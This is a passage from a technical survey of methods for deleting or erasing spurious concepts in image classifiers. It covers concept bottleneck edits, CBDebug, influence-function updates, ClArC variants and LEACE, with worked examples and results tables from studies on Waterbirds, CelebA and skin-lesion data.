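The directions can come from example photographs, as in TCAV. If the network is CLIP, no photographs are needed, because images and text share a space and the position of the word "stripes" in it is the direction for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

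This convenience can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a model with 527 word concepts was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a readout that used CLIP's activations directly. A hybrid version, which adds a second readout from the activations, reached 69.1%. However, the second readout can bypass a veto, because the activations still contain information about any concept the operator deletes.

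### Early evidence for deletion

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried two kinds of edit. The first sets a concept's weight for one class to zero. The second also enlarges the remaining positive weights for that class, so that the class's positive weights add up to the same total as before the edit.

Deleting a concept can leave an error uncorrected unless the weights of the remaining concepts are enlarged. Suppose every keyboard in the training set has a cat beside it, and the keyboard class has a weight of 1.0 for "keys" and 3.0 for "cat". A photograph of a keyboard without a cat then scores 1.0 × 1 + 3.0 × 0 = 1.0 for that class. If another class scores 1.5, the model is wrong, and deleting "cat" doesn't help because "cat" added nothing to the score. Enlarging the weight of "keys" to 4.0 corrects the prediction.

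Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both edits on ten tasks built from MetaShift. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs did not. The researchers knew which concept to delete. Deletion alone raised average accuracy on the affected classes from 65.6% to 68.6%, and deletion with enlarged weights raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on photographs like those in the test gave 85.9%. The hybrid model gained less, rising from 65.7% to 71.3% with deletion and enlarged weights. The researchers attributed the smaller gain to information about the deleted concept that remained in the second readout.

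Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers then each edited models for nine tasks with five classes. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the class with a planted coincidence, and selected which to delete. Nobody told them what the coincidence was, and they saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per task in 34 seconds.

| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
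|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Same number of deletions, chosen at random | 60.4% |
| Participants' deletions | 71.9% |
| Deletions chosen with the help of test images | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on images like those in the test | 82.4% |

All 30 participants raised average accuracy across the nine tasks, and 8 raised it on every task. Random deletions slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the participants' choices. The gain varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on keyboards, whose training photographs all contained cats, rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, but accuracy on paintings photographed with lamps rose only from 58.0% to 60.7%.

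An edit could also raise accuracy on one class by making the model predict that class too often. This seems to have been a minor effect in the hybrid model. Its accuracy on keyboards rose by 26.8 points, which alone would add about 5.4 points to overall accuracy with five classes of equal size. Overall accuracy rose by 4.7 points, so the other four classes lost little.

### Deleting half of a bird model

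Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, ran a more extreme test. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on CLIP's activations and named each feature with the closest of 20,000 common English words. They then trained a readout on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its matching background, and kept only the five largest weights for each class. The concepts for waterbirds were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Those for landbirds included "sparrow", "parrot", "crow" and "forest".

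The researchers sorted the concepts into bird and background themselves, deleted one kind or the other, and did not retrain.

| Test group | All concepts | Bird concepts only | Background concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

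Deleting the background concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 13.8 points and lowered accuracy on the familiar combinations by less than 2 points. This is good evidence that deletion can work when sound concepts remain.

Even with only bird concepts in the readout, the model did 20 points worse on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water, which suggests that the concepts' names don't fully describe what they respond to. Some waterbirds may be harder to see against land, but the "gull" concept probably also responds to the sea.

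The last column suggests the same problem in reverse, with concepts such as "canoeing" carrying some information about the bird. A model that used only the background would treat all birds on water alike. This one called 85.8% of the waterbirds on water "waterbird", so if it had used only the background, it would have mislabeled about 85.8% of the landbirds on water too and got 14.2% right. It got 28.5% right. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts probably retain coincidences CLIP has learned. In one example, the concept "plane" is active in a picture of an airport terminal.

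### When deletion made the model worse

Enouen and Galhotra deleted the concepts that real users had marked and measured worst-group accuracy before and after. They also tried ordinary retraining, which continues training on the original data without the deleted concepts. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Model and dataset | Original | After deletion | After deletion and ordinary retraining |
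|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 33.2% ± 6.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% ± 2.2 | 73.9% ± 15.0 | 84.4% ± 2.7 |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 72.5% ± 1.0 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% ± 2.0 | 55.0% ± 2.6 | 53.3% ± 2.1 |

Deletion improved the results of PIP-Net, the patch-based network, by about as much as they normally varied. For the Post-hoc CBM, deletion lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on both datasets.

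Enouen and Galhotra attribute the drop to over-reliance. A model that has learned to rely mostly on the background may have no good evidence left once the background concepts are deleted. The Post-hoc CBM used roughly 10 to 30 concepts and PIP-Net 100 to 200, so each deletion removed a larger share of the Post-hoc CBM's evidence.

The way word scores are calculated may add to the damage. A picture's similarity to the word "water" is rarely zero, even when it shows no water. Suppose the similarity is 0.20 for a forest and 0.28 for a lake, the weight is 50, and the readout adds a constant of −12. On this concept alone, the forest scores −2 and the lake +2, which separates them well. If the operator deletes "water", both score −12, because the constant remains but the contribution it offset is gone. The model then classifies nearly every bird as a landbird until the constant is refitted.

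When the language model GPT-3.5-turbo chose the deletions, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 2.5% while average accuracy stayed at 64.6%. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 19.9%, far worse than guessing between blond and dark hair, so the deletion must have pushed most faces into the wrong class.

This also helps explain why the studies' results differ. Rao and colleagues trained their readout without a constant term, and most features of a sparse autoencoder are exactly zero when their concept is absent, so deleting a concept affects few images that lack it. Participants in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study edited the readout for only one class out of five. Enouen and Galhotra's users deleted each marked concept for the whole task, and their models were already performing poorly.

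### How a concept survives its own deletion

Enouen and Galhotra describe a second failure, leakage, in which the model keeps using a deleted concept under other names, as the bird model in the first section did with "boat".

One cause is that concepts occur together in the training data. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained a network to score 112 labelled attributes of birds from CUB, then edited the bill out of a photograph. The network still gave high scores to concepts that describe the bill, two of them even after the researchers removed the whole head.

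One experiment measured the effect with computer-generated scenes that contained two to four shapes out of a possible six. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) always appeared together. On test scenes where the two appeared independently, the network was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognise the torus and to report both shapes whenever it detected one.

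Deleting "torus" from such a model would achieve very little, since the "icosphere" score is really a second torus detector. An operator could not discover this from ordinary test accuracy, because the two shapes would also appear together in the test images.

Recognition of the icosphere began to decline when the correlation between the two shapes reached about 0.9 with the full training set, and at lower correlations with less training data. For comparison, the correlation between bird type and background in the Waterbirds training set is about 0.87.

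Heidemann and colleagues report promising first results from training a separate network for each concept and giving extra weight to images that contain only one of the two concepts. This pushes each network to learn what distinguishes them.

### What ordinary retraining learns

Retraining should repair over-reliance on a deleted concept, because the model can learn to make more use of the concepts that remain. But the background still coincides with the class in the training data, so any remaining concept that reflects the background will also help lower the training loss.

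Ordinary retraining after deletion raised the Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 33.2%, above the original 25.8%. On MetaShift it only undid the harm of the deletion, and PIP-Net did slightly worse with retraining than with deletion alone.

The concept lists show what the retrained readouts used. On Waterbirds, "sea" and "water" replaced "beach", "harbor" and "lake" among the strongest concepts for waterbirds, and "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. On MetaShift, where cats tended to appear indoors, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as a concept that helped to identify them.

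Retraining can easily replace a deleted concept with a related one because the model has a bank of several hundred words and a penalty that keeps the list short. While the model uses "lake", "water" adds little and has a weight of zero, so it never appears on the operator's list. Once "lake" is deleted, giving weight to "water" lowers the loss. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) describes a similar pattern for shortcuts more broadly, in which suppressing one strengthens another.

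An operator could delete "sea" and "water" in a second round, then whatever replaces them in a third. Each round would remove a real background cue, but there are many possible replacements, and some do not look like background concepts. For example, after ordinary retraining, "green primary color" was one of the strongest concepts for landbirds. It nominally describes plumage, but it could also match the green of a forest background.

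### Changing the data with CBDebug

Enouen and Galhotra's own method, CBDebug, uses the operator's deletions to weaken the coincidence in the training data. They call its three steps label, reweight and augment.

The label step runs every training image through the original model and records its scores for the deleted concepts. If the operator deletes "beach", "lake" and "forest", each image gets three numbers, **v**, that describe its background. These numbers replace the group labels that methods such as group DRO need. Errors in the scores carry over to the next step, however. If the "forest" score responds partly to landbirds, that step will treat some landbird features as background.

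The reweighting step looks for weights that would make the background useless for predicting the class. CBDebug pairs each image's **v** with its class y, then makes a second copy of these pairs in which it has shuffled the classes at random. Shuffling destroys any link between background and class. A small classifier then learns to estimate η, the probability that a given pair comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of an image is

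$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Pairs that are common in the real data but no more common than others in the shuffled data get low weights, and pairs that are rare in the real data get high weights. For example, if half of 100 images show waterbirds, half have water backgrounds, and 90 show a bird on its matching background, then 45 show a waterbird on water. Shuffling gives an average of 25 images for each combination of bird and background. For a waterbird on water, η is therefore 25 / (25 + 45) = 0.36 and u is 25 / 45 = 0.56.

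| Group | Real images | Shuffled images | η | Weight u | Real images × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |
| Waterbird on land | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird on water | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird on land | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |

Every group now counts as 25 images, so the background does not predict the class, and relying on it does not help the model during training.

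In practice, the weights are less exact. To make them steadier, CBDebug averages over five shuffles and estimates η for each image with a classifier that was not trained on that image. For one user's deletions on Waterbirds, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. Exact group labels would have given about 14.7 and 0.27. By total weight, the share of waterbirds that were on land rose from 5% to about 39%, while the share of landbirds that were on land fell from 95% to about 88%. The correlation between bird type and background would disappear only if these shares were equal, so the method weakened it considerably but did not remove it.

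Large weights also cause trouble of their own. If a few dozen images count for a large part of the loss, training can become unstable and the model may simply memorise them. The augmentation step therefore alters some of the typical images, so that their backgrounds become less reliable as evidence. The chance of altering an image is

$$p = \left(\frac{u_{\max}-u}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

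The rarest images have the highest weight and a chance of 0, so they stay as they are. The most typical have a chance of 1. With γ = 2, the value Enouen and Galhotra mostly used, an image with a weight of 3 in the example above would have a chance of about 0.20.

For PIP-Net, the alteration pastes in patches that show a deleted concept, for example bamboo over part of a waterbird on a lake. For the Post-hoc CBM, it blends 75% of the original image with 25% of a generated picture of a deleted concept. The class label stays the same. The program picks the deleted concept at random, so it sometimes adds more water to an image of a waterbird on a lake.

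Finally, CBDebug retrains the model on the altered and weighted images. In PIP-Net, this changes the whole network, so it can learn new patches. In the Post-hoc CBM, it changes only the readout, so the word scores stay the same. If "gull" responds to the sea, CBDebug can lower that word's weight but cannot make it respond to gulls alone.

### How well it worked

The next table compares the worst-group accuracy of the full CBDebug method with that of two versions that each leave out one of its last two steps. All three use the same deletions, made by real users.

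| Model and dataset | Reweighting only | Augmentation only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 51.9% ± 16.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 87.3% ± 1.8 | 86.3% ± 4.5 | 89.3% ± 1.3 |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 75.5% ± 2.9 | 79.4% ± 4.3 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 56.1% ± 1.3 | 55.6% ± 3.3 | 57.3% ± 3.1 |

CBDebug beat the original model, deletion alone and ordinary retraining in all four tests. On Waterbirds with the Post-hoc CBM, it doubled the original worst-group accuracy, from 25.8% to 51.9%. With PIP-Net, it also beat ProtoPDebug, which reached 71.6% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on MetaShift in this comparison. Average accuracy rose in every test, so these gains did not lower accuracy on the common groups.

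Results for the Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds vary widely, with one standard deviation either side of the 51.9% average running from about 36% to 68%. Reweighting alone has a higher average, 55.6%, but the figures come from six sessions on only three trained models, so they don't show whether it is really better there. Enouen and Galhotra warn that results with this model depend heavily on the random starting point, so an operator who debugs one model can't count on getting the average result.

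Augmentation seems to matter more for PIP-Net, where the full method did better than either step alone on both datasets. This may be because PIP-Net can learn from a pasted patch of bamboo by adjusting the layers that detect it, whereas the Post-hoc CBM can adjust only its readout. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The new concept lists are also encouraging but imperfect. After CBDebug, the strongest concepts for waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset were all bird parts or shapes, such as "duck-like body" and "orange wings". Two bamboo concepts that had been among PIP-Net's six most active disappeared. But on MetaShift, the strongest concepts for cats included an irrelevant one, "bird".

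Automatic debiasing is the obvious alternative because it needs no operator. With PIP-Net on Waterbirds, CBDebug reached 79.4%, compared with 71.7% for JTT and 75.4% for a similar method called Learning from Failure. Enouen and Galhotra tuned JTT and Learning from Failure without group labels. This is fair if nobody has such labels, but JTT reportedly reached 86.7% elsewhere with group labels for tuning and a different network.

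### Replacing the operator with a language model

Enouen and Galhotra let GPT-3.5-turbo choose the deletions for the Post-hoc CBM, which made it easy to add two datasets, CelebA and ISIC. ISIC contains skin-lesion photographs in which rulers, ink marks, gel bubbles and other traces of the examination can correlate with the diagnosis. They measure performance on ISIC by AUROC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for ranking every malignant lesion above every benign one.

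| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | ISIC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 8.7% | 39.3 |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 6.5% | 41.7 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 79.9% | 22.2% | 37.7 |
| Reweighting only | 73.9% | 53.3% | 52.6 |
| Augmentation only | 71.5% | 38.9% | 18.6 |
| CBDebug | 68.7% | 51.3% | 58.0 |

On CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 42.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 7.5. Some loss is expected because gender helps predict hair colour in this dataset, and an operator who objects to using gender may well accept it. But reweighting alone lowered average accuracy by only 2.3 points and did slightly better on the worst group. Most of the loss therefore looks like a side effect of augmentation rather than a necessary result of the veto.

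On CelebA, the original model had relied on "male face" and "female face". After CBDebug, the deleted concepts were gone, but the strongest concepts for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house" as well as "dark color", which makes sense. An operator would have good reason to delete several of these new concepts.

On ISIC, the uncorrected model did worse than guessing, which can happen when the coincidences a model relies on don't hold in the test data. The corrected model did better, but at 58.0 (standard deviation 11.6) it is still little better than guessing. Augmentation alone made performance much worse, perhaps because blending generated pictures into medical photographs produces images unlike any real lesion. Enouen and Galhotra raised γ to 5 on this dataset so that fewer images would be altered.

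On Waterbirds, CBDebug reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% when GPT-3.5-turbo chose the concepts to delete, compared with 51.9% when real users did. GPT-3.5-turbo marked more concepts than people did. Marking too many does little harm on a benchmark where every background cue is a coincidence, but it would do more harm in a task where some of those cues are legitimate.

### Skipping the retraining

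Retraining a large model after every veto can take hours. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) avoid this by approximating the retrained model with influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a fitted model would change if its training data changed slightly.

Training ends at weights where the loss is at a minimum and its slope is zero. Deleting a concept changes the loss, so the slope **g** at the old weights is no longer zero. With the Hessian **H**, which Proto-RSet also uses, one step leads to approximately the new minimum:

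$$\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{new}} = \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{old}} - \mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g}$$

In the Proto-RSet example with the beak and water prototypes, changing the water weight from 2.0 to 0 makes the slope of the loss with respect to the beak weight 0.08 × (−2.0) = −0.16. The curvature for the beak weight is 0.10, so the step is 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6 and the weight rises from 1.0 to 2.6. This is exactly the best weight found earlier, because the loss in this example is quadratic. In a real network, the step is an approximation.

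Hu and colleagues apply influence functions twice, first to the part of the network that scores the concepts and then to the readout. Deleting a concept changes the number of outputs, which influence functions cannot handle directly, so they keep the concept's place and fill it with zeros until the calculation is over. They also replace the Hessian with an approximation that takes less computation.

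After ten concepts were deleted from a bird model trained on CUB, full retraining took 87 minutes and gave an F1 of 0.781. An approximation of retraining took about 35 seconds and gave 0.779. On CelebA, full retraining took 356 minutes and gave an F1 of 0.378, while the approximation took 2.5 minutes and gave 0.376.

The method therefore reproduces the accuracy of retraining very well, but the retraining it approximates is ordinary retraining on the original data. If that would replace "forest" with "bamboo", a good approximation will do the same in seconds. Hu and colleagues deleted concepts at random in these tests, so they did not test how the method handles shortcuts. In principle, someone could compute the slope with CBDebug's weights, so that the step leads toward a model trained on the corrected data, but Hu and colleagues did not try this.

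### Choosing concepts at prediction time

Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, prepare for deletions in advance. Their readout is a small neural network that receives the concept scores **c** and a mask **m**, which has a 1 for each concept in use and a 0 for each one withdrawn:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{c}} = \begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{c}\odot\mathbf{m}\\ \mathbf{m}\end{pmatrix}$$

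The upper half sets the scores of withdrawn concepts to zero, and the lower half lets the network distinguish a withdrawn concept from one that is absent from the picture. If "water" is in use and has a score of 0, the photograph probably shows no water. If "water" has been withdrawn, its score is 0 whether or not the photograph shows water.

For each batch of training images, the program draws the number of concepts to use, then picks that many at random. Training the network on many different subsets lets an operator later withdraw any concept without retraining. Barker and colleagues suggest that someone might want to exclude biological sex or subjective attractiveness. Different operators can also use the same model with different lists of concepts.

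On CUB, the model reached its best accuracy with 6 of 28 concepts, which a program chose by searching for the most informative combination. In 900 selections that Barker and colleagues collected for bird photographs, participants differed in how many concepts they wanted and tended to favour less informative ones. Letting an operator forbid a few concepts and leaving the rest to the program may therefore preserve more accuracy than asking her to pick the whole list.

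Training with missing concepts should protect against over-reliance, since the network has often had to make predictions without "water". It does not protect against leakage and may even encourage it. When "water" is withdrawn during training, the images still show most waterbirds on water, so the network can lower its loss by inferring the water from boats. An operator who later withdraws "water" then gets a model already trained to bypass her veto. Because the readout is no longer linear, she also cannot detect this from the weight of "boat".

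## How can a concept be removed from an ordinary network that has no concept layer?

An ordinary image classifier has neither prototypes nor a list of named concepts, so an operator who suspects that a skin-cancer classifier relies on band-aids cannot look up the weight of "band-aid" and set it to zero. She has to estimate a concept direction from examples, as TCAV does. She can then remove that direction from the activations, retrain the layers that use it, or change the weights that produce it. Some methods don't use directions and let her edit a simpler copy of the network instead.

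### Projecting out a direction

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) introduced Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC, in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. An artifact here is a spurious concept such as a watermark or a band-aid.

The operator supplies two sets of images, one with the artefact and one without, and a program fits a direction **v** of length 1 to their activations at one layer, as in TCAV. It also computes **z**, the average activations of the images without the artefact. The projective version, P-ClArC, then adds a step after that layer which replaces the activations **a** of every new image with

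$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{v}\,\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{z})\big)$$

The term in brackets is how much further the image lies along **v** than the average image without the artefact. Subtracting it puts every image at the same position along **v** and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, with **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and **z** = (2, 1), so the average artefact-free image has position 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along **v**. The rest of the network computes the score −0.5a₁ + a₂ − 2, and a positive score means "harmless mole".

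| Photograph | Activations | Position along **v** | Corrected activations | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma beside a band-aid | (3, 4) | 5 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Harmless mole, no band-aid | (2, 3.5) | 4 | (0.8, 1.9) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The melanoma lies 3 units too far along **v**, so P-ClArC subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and corrects the diagnosis. But it also shifts the harmless mole by 2 units and makes a correct diagnosis wrong. The method assumes that images without the artefact hardly vary along **v**, but this mole differs from the others in that direction, perhaps because pale skin also activates it.

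When the rest of the network is linear, as here, the projection is equivalent to changing the weights. The corrected score is −0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ − 1, and adding any multiple of **v** to the activations leaves it unchanged. In a deeper network, the input to the later layers likewise doesn't vary along **v**. The projection removes only this direction, so any trace of the band-aid in other directions still reaches the decision.

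The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact instead of removing it. It moves a random share of images from all classes to the average position of images with the artefact, then continues training the later layers. The artefact no longer helps to tell the classes apart, so this training encourages the network to use something else. P-ClArC needs no such training, but Anders and colleagues point out that it only suppresses the artefact and doesn't let the network learn better evidence.

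### What the first tests showed

In one test of A-ClArC, Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the training images of one handwritten digit. When they coloured every test image, some networks fell to about 10% accuracy. After fine-tuning with colour added to all ten digits, every network did almost as well on the coloured test images as on the ordinary ones, where accuracy was about 99%. On ImageNet, adding artefacts directly to the pixels clearly helped against Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons and against a jigsaw pattern, but had little effect on several weaker artefacts.

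P-ClArC was tested on a network that classified skin lesions with 82.15% accuracy. Colourful band-aids appeared only beside one kind of harmless mole. Adding the band-aid direction to every image's activations at a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of the mole class from 0.51 to 0.94. P-ClArC's projection returned both probabilities almost to their original values.

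This test is partly circular, because the projection removes the same vector that the researchers had added. It would succeed even if the vector represented something other than band-aids. Anders and colleagues therefore also compared heat maps of real photographs, which showed the network relying less on the band-aids and more on the moles.

A test on faces went less well. A network that classified faces as male or female relied on shirt collars, which were common among the men in its training data. The researchers estimated the collar direction from two hand-picked sets of photographs, all of men. The heat maps suggest that the direction also included uncovered ears. On some photographs of women, the network relied on the collar more after the projection, although this veto should protect women with collars in particular.

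The operator's examples can also fail to isolate the concept. Anders and colleagues wanted to remove rounded picture corners from the class "stole", a kind of shawl, but every photograph with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. When applied at a later layer, the projection mainly reduced the network's reliance on the stole. More generally, fixed patterns such as borders were easier to remove at early layers, while varied objects such as mannequin heads were easier to remove at late ones.

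### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, fine-tune the network so that its output does not change along the direction. Their method, RR-ClArC, applies the idea of Ross and colleagues to a concept direction instead of marked pixels. It adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\,[\,\mathbf{m}\cdot \tilde{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{a}(x))\,]\cdot \mathbf{h}\big)^2$$

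Here **h** is the artefact's direction, **f̃** computes the class scores from the activations, and **m** selects the classes to correct. The squared quantity is the sensitivity that TCAV measures, applied to the selected scores. The researchers freeze the layers up to the one where they measured **h**, because **h** might otherwise stop representing the artefact.

In the two-activation example, the score rises by 0.5 per unit along **v**, so the penalty is 0.25. Fine-tuning can bring the penalty to zero with the weights −0.8 and 0.6, as the projection did, but it can also adjust the constant. With a constant of −0.25, the melanoma scores −0.25 and the harmless mole 0.25, so both diagnoses are right.

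Dreyer and colleagues tested the method with four artefacts. They brightened X-rays of children's hands from one age group, hid a message in the least significant bits of some skin photographs, and put a timestamp on ImageNet pictures of the tench, a fish. The fourth artefact, shirt collars in CelebA, occurred naturally with dark hair. The table gives accuracy for one network, VGG-16, first on clean images and then on images with the artefact.

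| Artefact | Original | Pixel masks (Ross and colleagues) | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, hand X-rays | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Hidden message, skin lesions | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| Timestamp, ImageNet | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
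| Collar, CelebA | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

Pixel masks did not help against brightness, because a brightness mask has to cover the whole image. For all four artefacts, RR-ClArC had the highest or joint highest accuracy on images containing the artefact, and this was also true for two other networks. It sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images. With EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA, for example, accuracy on collar images rose from 58.3% to 77.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.6% to 92.0%.

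The correction did not always stop the network from using the artefact. On skin lesions, the hidden message still lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 74.3% to 57.0% after the correction. One reason may be that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so a network can have a gradient of zero at every training image and still respond when an artefact moves the activations a long way.

The result also depends on finding the right direction. Suppose one activation rises with both the artefact and bright lighting, and a second rises with lighting alone. The classifier that TCAV fits will subtract the second from the first to cancel the lighting, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding the artefact moves an image along (1, 0), and projecting out (1, −1) leaves part of that movement. Dreyer and colleagues instead used the direction from the average activations without the artefact to the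 average with it. Its cosine similarity to the average change caused by adding the artefact was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from fitted classifiers.

RR-ClArC can also veto a concept for a single class. Both older versions of ClArC made VGG-16 worse at recognising classes such as "digital clock", for which something like a timestamp is reasonable evidence. When Dreyer and colleagues penalised only the score for "tench", accuracy on those classes was maintained. As in the wolf and dog example, though, a timestamp can still favour "tench" by lowering the scores of other classes.

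### Correcting only some images

The harmless mole in the table above had no band-aid, so there was no reason to correct it. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) apply the projection only when an image meets a condition. The condition can be that the network has predicted a class associated with the artefact, that a separate detector has found the artefact, or both. They also propose, but do not test, a version in which a doctor looks at the heat map and triggers the correction herself. That would take her one click per image, once someone has supplied the examples needed to find the direction.

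The researchers tested the first three conditions on photographs of skin lesions, where band-aids, skin markers and light reflections correlate with particular diagnoses. The table shows accuracy on clean photographs and on photographs with an added reflection.

| When the projection applies | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
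| Always | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Associated class predicted | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Artefact detected | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Projecting the artefacts out of every image lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 points. Applying the projection only when the conditions were met prevented most of this damage but left some artefacts in place. Requiring an artefact to be detected first protected clean images well but corrected few of the reflections in VGG-16, probably because the detector missed many of them.

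An experiment with computer-generated birds shows that an unconditional projection can appear to fix a network while damaging it. Bareeva and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two kinds of bird to answer "class 1" whenever an image contained a green box. After the projection, it classified every class 0 bird with a green box correctly, up from 12.1%, but its accuracy on images without the box fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. That accuracy and its F1 score of 28.6 are what a network would get by assigning every bird to class 0. The green-box direction overlapped with the features of class 1, so the projection had removed both. Applying the correction only when a box was detected gave 97.0% accuracy with the box and 97.6% without it.

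Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the condition does not fix the projection. When a photograph contains a band-aid, the correction can still remove valid evidence about the lesion beside it.

### Labels for medical images

All these corrections rely on someone marking which images contain the artefact. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce this work for doctors. The operator starts with a few examples, from which the program estimates a direction. It then ranks all other images by how far they lie along that direction and shows her the highest-ranked ones. She corrects their labels, the program updates its estimate, and the process repeats.

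The researchers applied this to skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. When the artefact was a ruler beside a skin lesion or a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, the highest-ranked images labelled as free of it actually contained it. They report mitigating the artefacts they studied in two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

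Finding the first examples took more than one method. Grouping heat maps by similarity revealed the dark circle that a microscope leaves around a picture, but missed rulers, which appear in different places. Grouping images by their internal relevance scores revealed both. In chest X-rays, grouping the heat maps clearly showed an artificial change in brightness, but a map of the network's concepts did not.

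A pacemaker is a sign of heart disease, so its link with an enlarged heart may well hold in other hospitals. A doctor could still veto the concept on the grounds that a network relying on it will miss patients who have not yet been treated. Pahde and colleagues also warn that a network may represent lesion colours and natural skin tones together, so a veto on one would affect the other.

An independent comparison suggests that labels are a serious obstacle. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and several other methods with little data and very strong spurious correlations. Explanation-based methods generally did better than methods such as group DRO. But automatic labelling worked poorly for complex artefacts and very rare groups, and the validation data contained too few unusual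 images to choose settings reliably. The shortage of these images is a particular problem for RR-ClArC, because its penalty has to be tuned.

The most consistent method in the comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped develop. It generates slightly altered images that change the network's decision and uses them as extra training data, so it does not need group labels. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also aims to identify biases without labels, using gradients.

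### Erasing what a linear readout can find

ClArC removes one estimated direction but doesn't guarantee that the concept is unreadable afterwards. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, gives a formula for least-squares concept erasure that has a guarantee for linear readouts. After the edit, no linear readout can predict the concept from the activations better than giving every image the same answer, as measured by average loss on the data used for fitting.

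This holds when the activations have no covariance with the concept, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains. For a concept that is either present or absent, the average activations must be the same with and without it. The edit is simplest if someone has labelled every image:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0)(z-p)$$

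Here **x** holds the activations, z is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 otherwise, p is the share of images that contain it, and **μ**₁ and **μ**₀ are the average activations with and without it. The formula moves the two groups of activations toward each other until their averages are equal.
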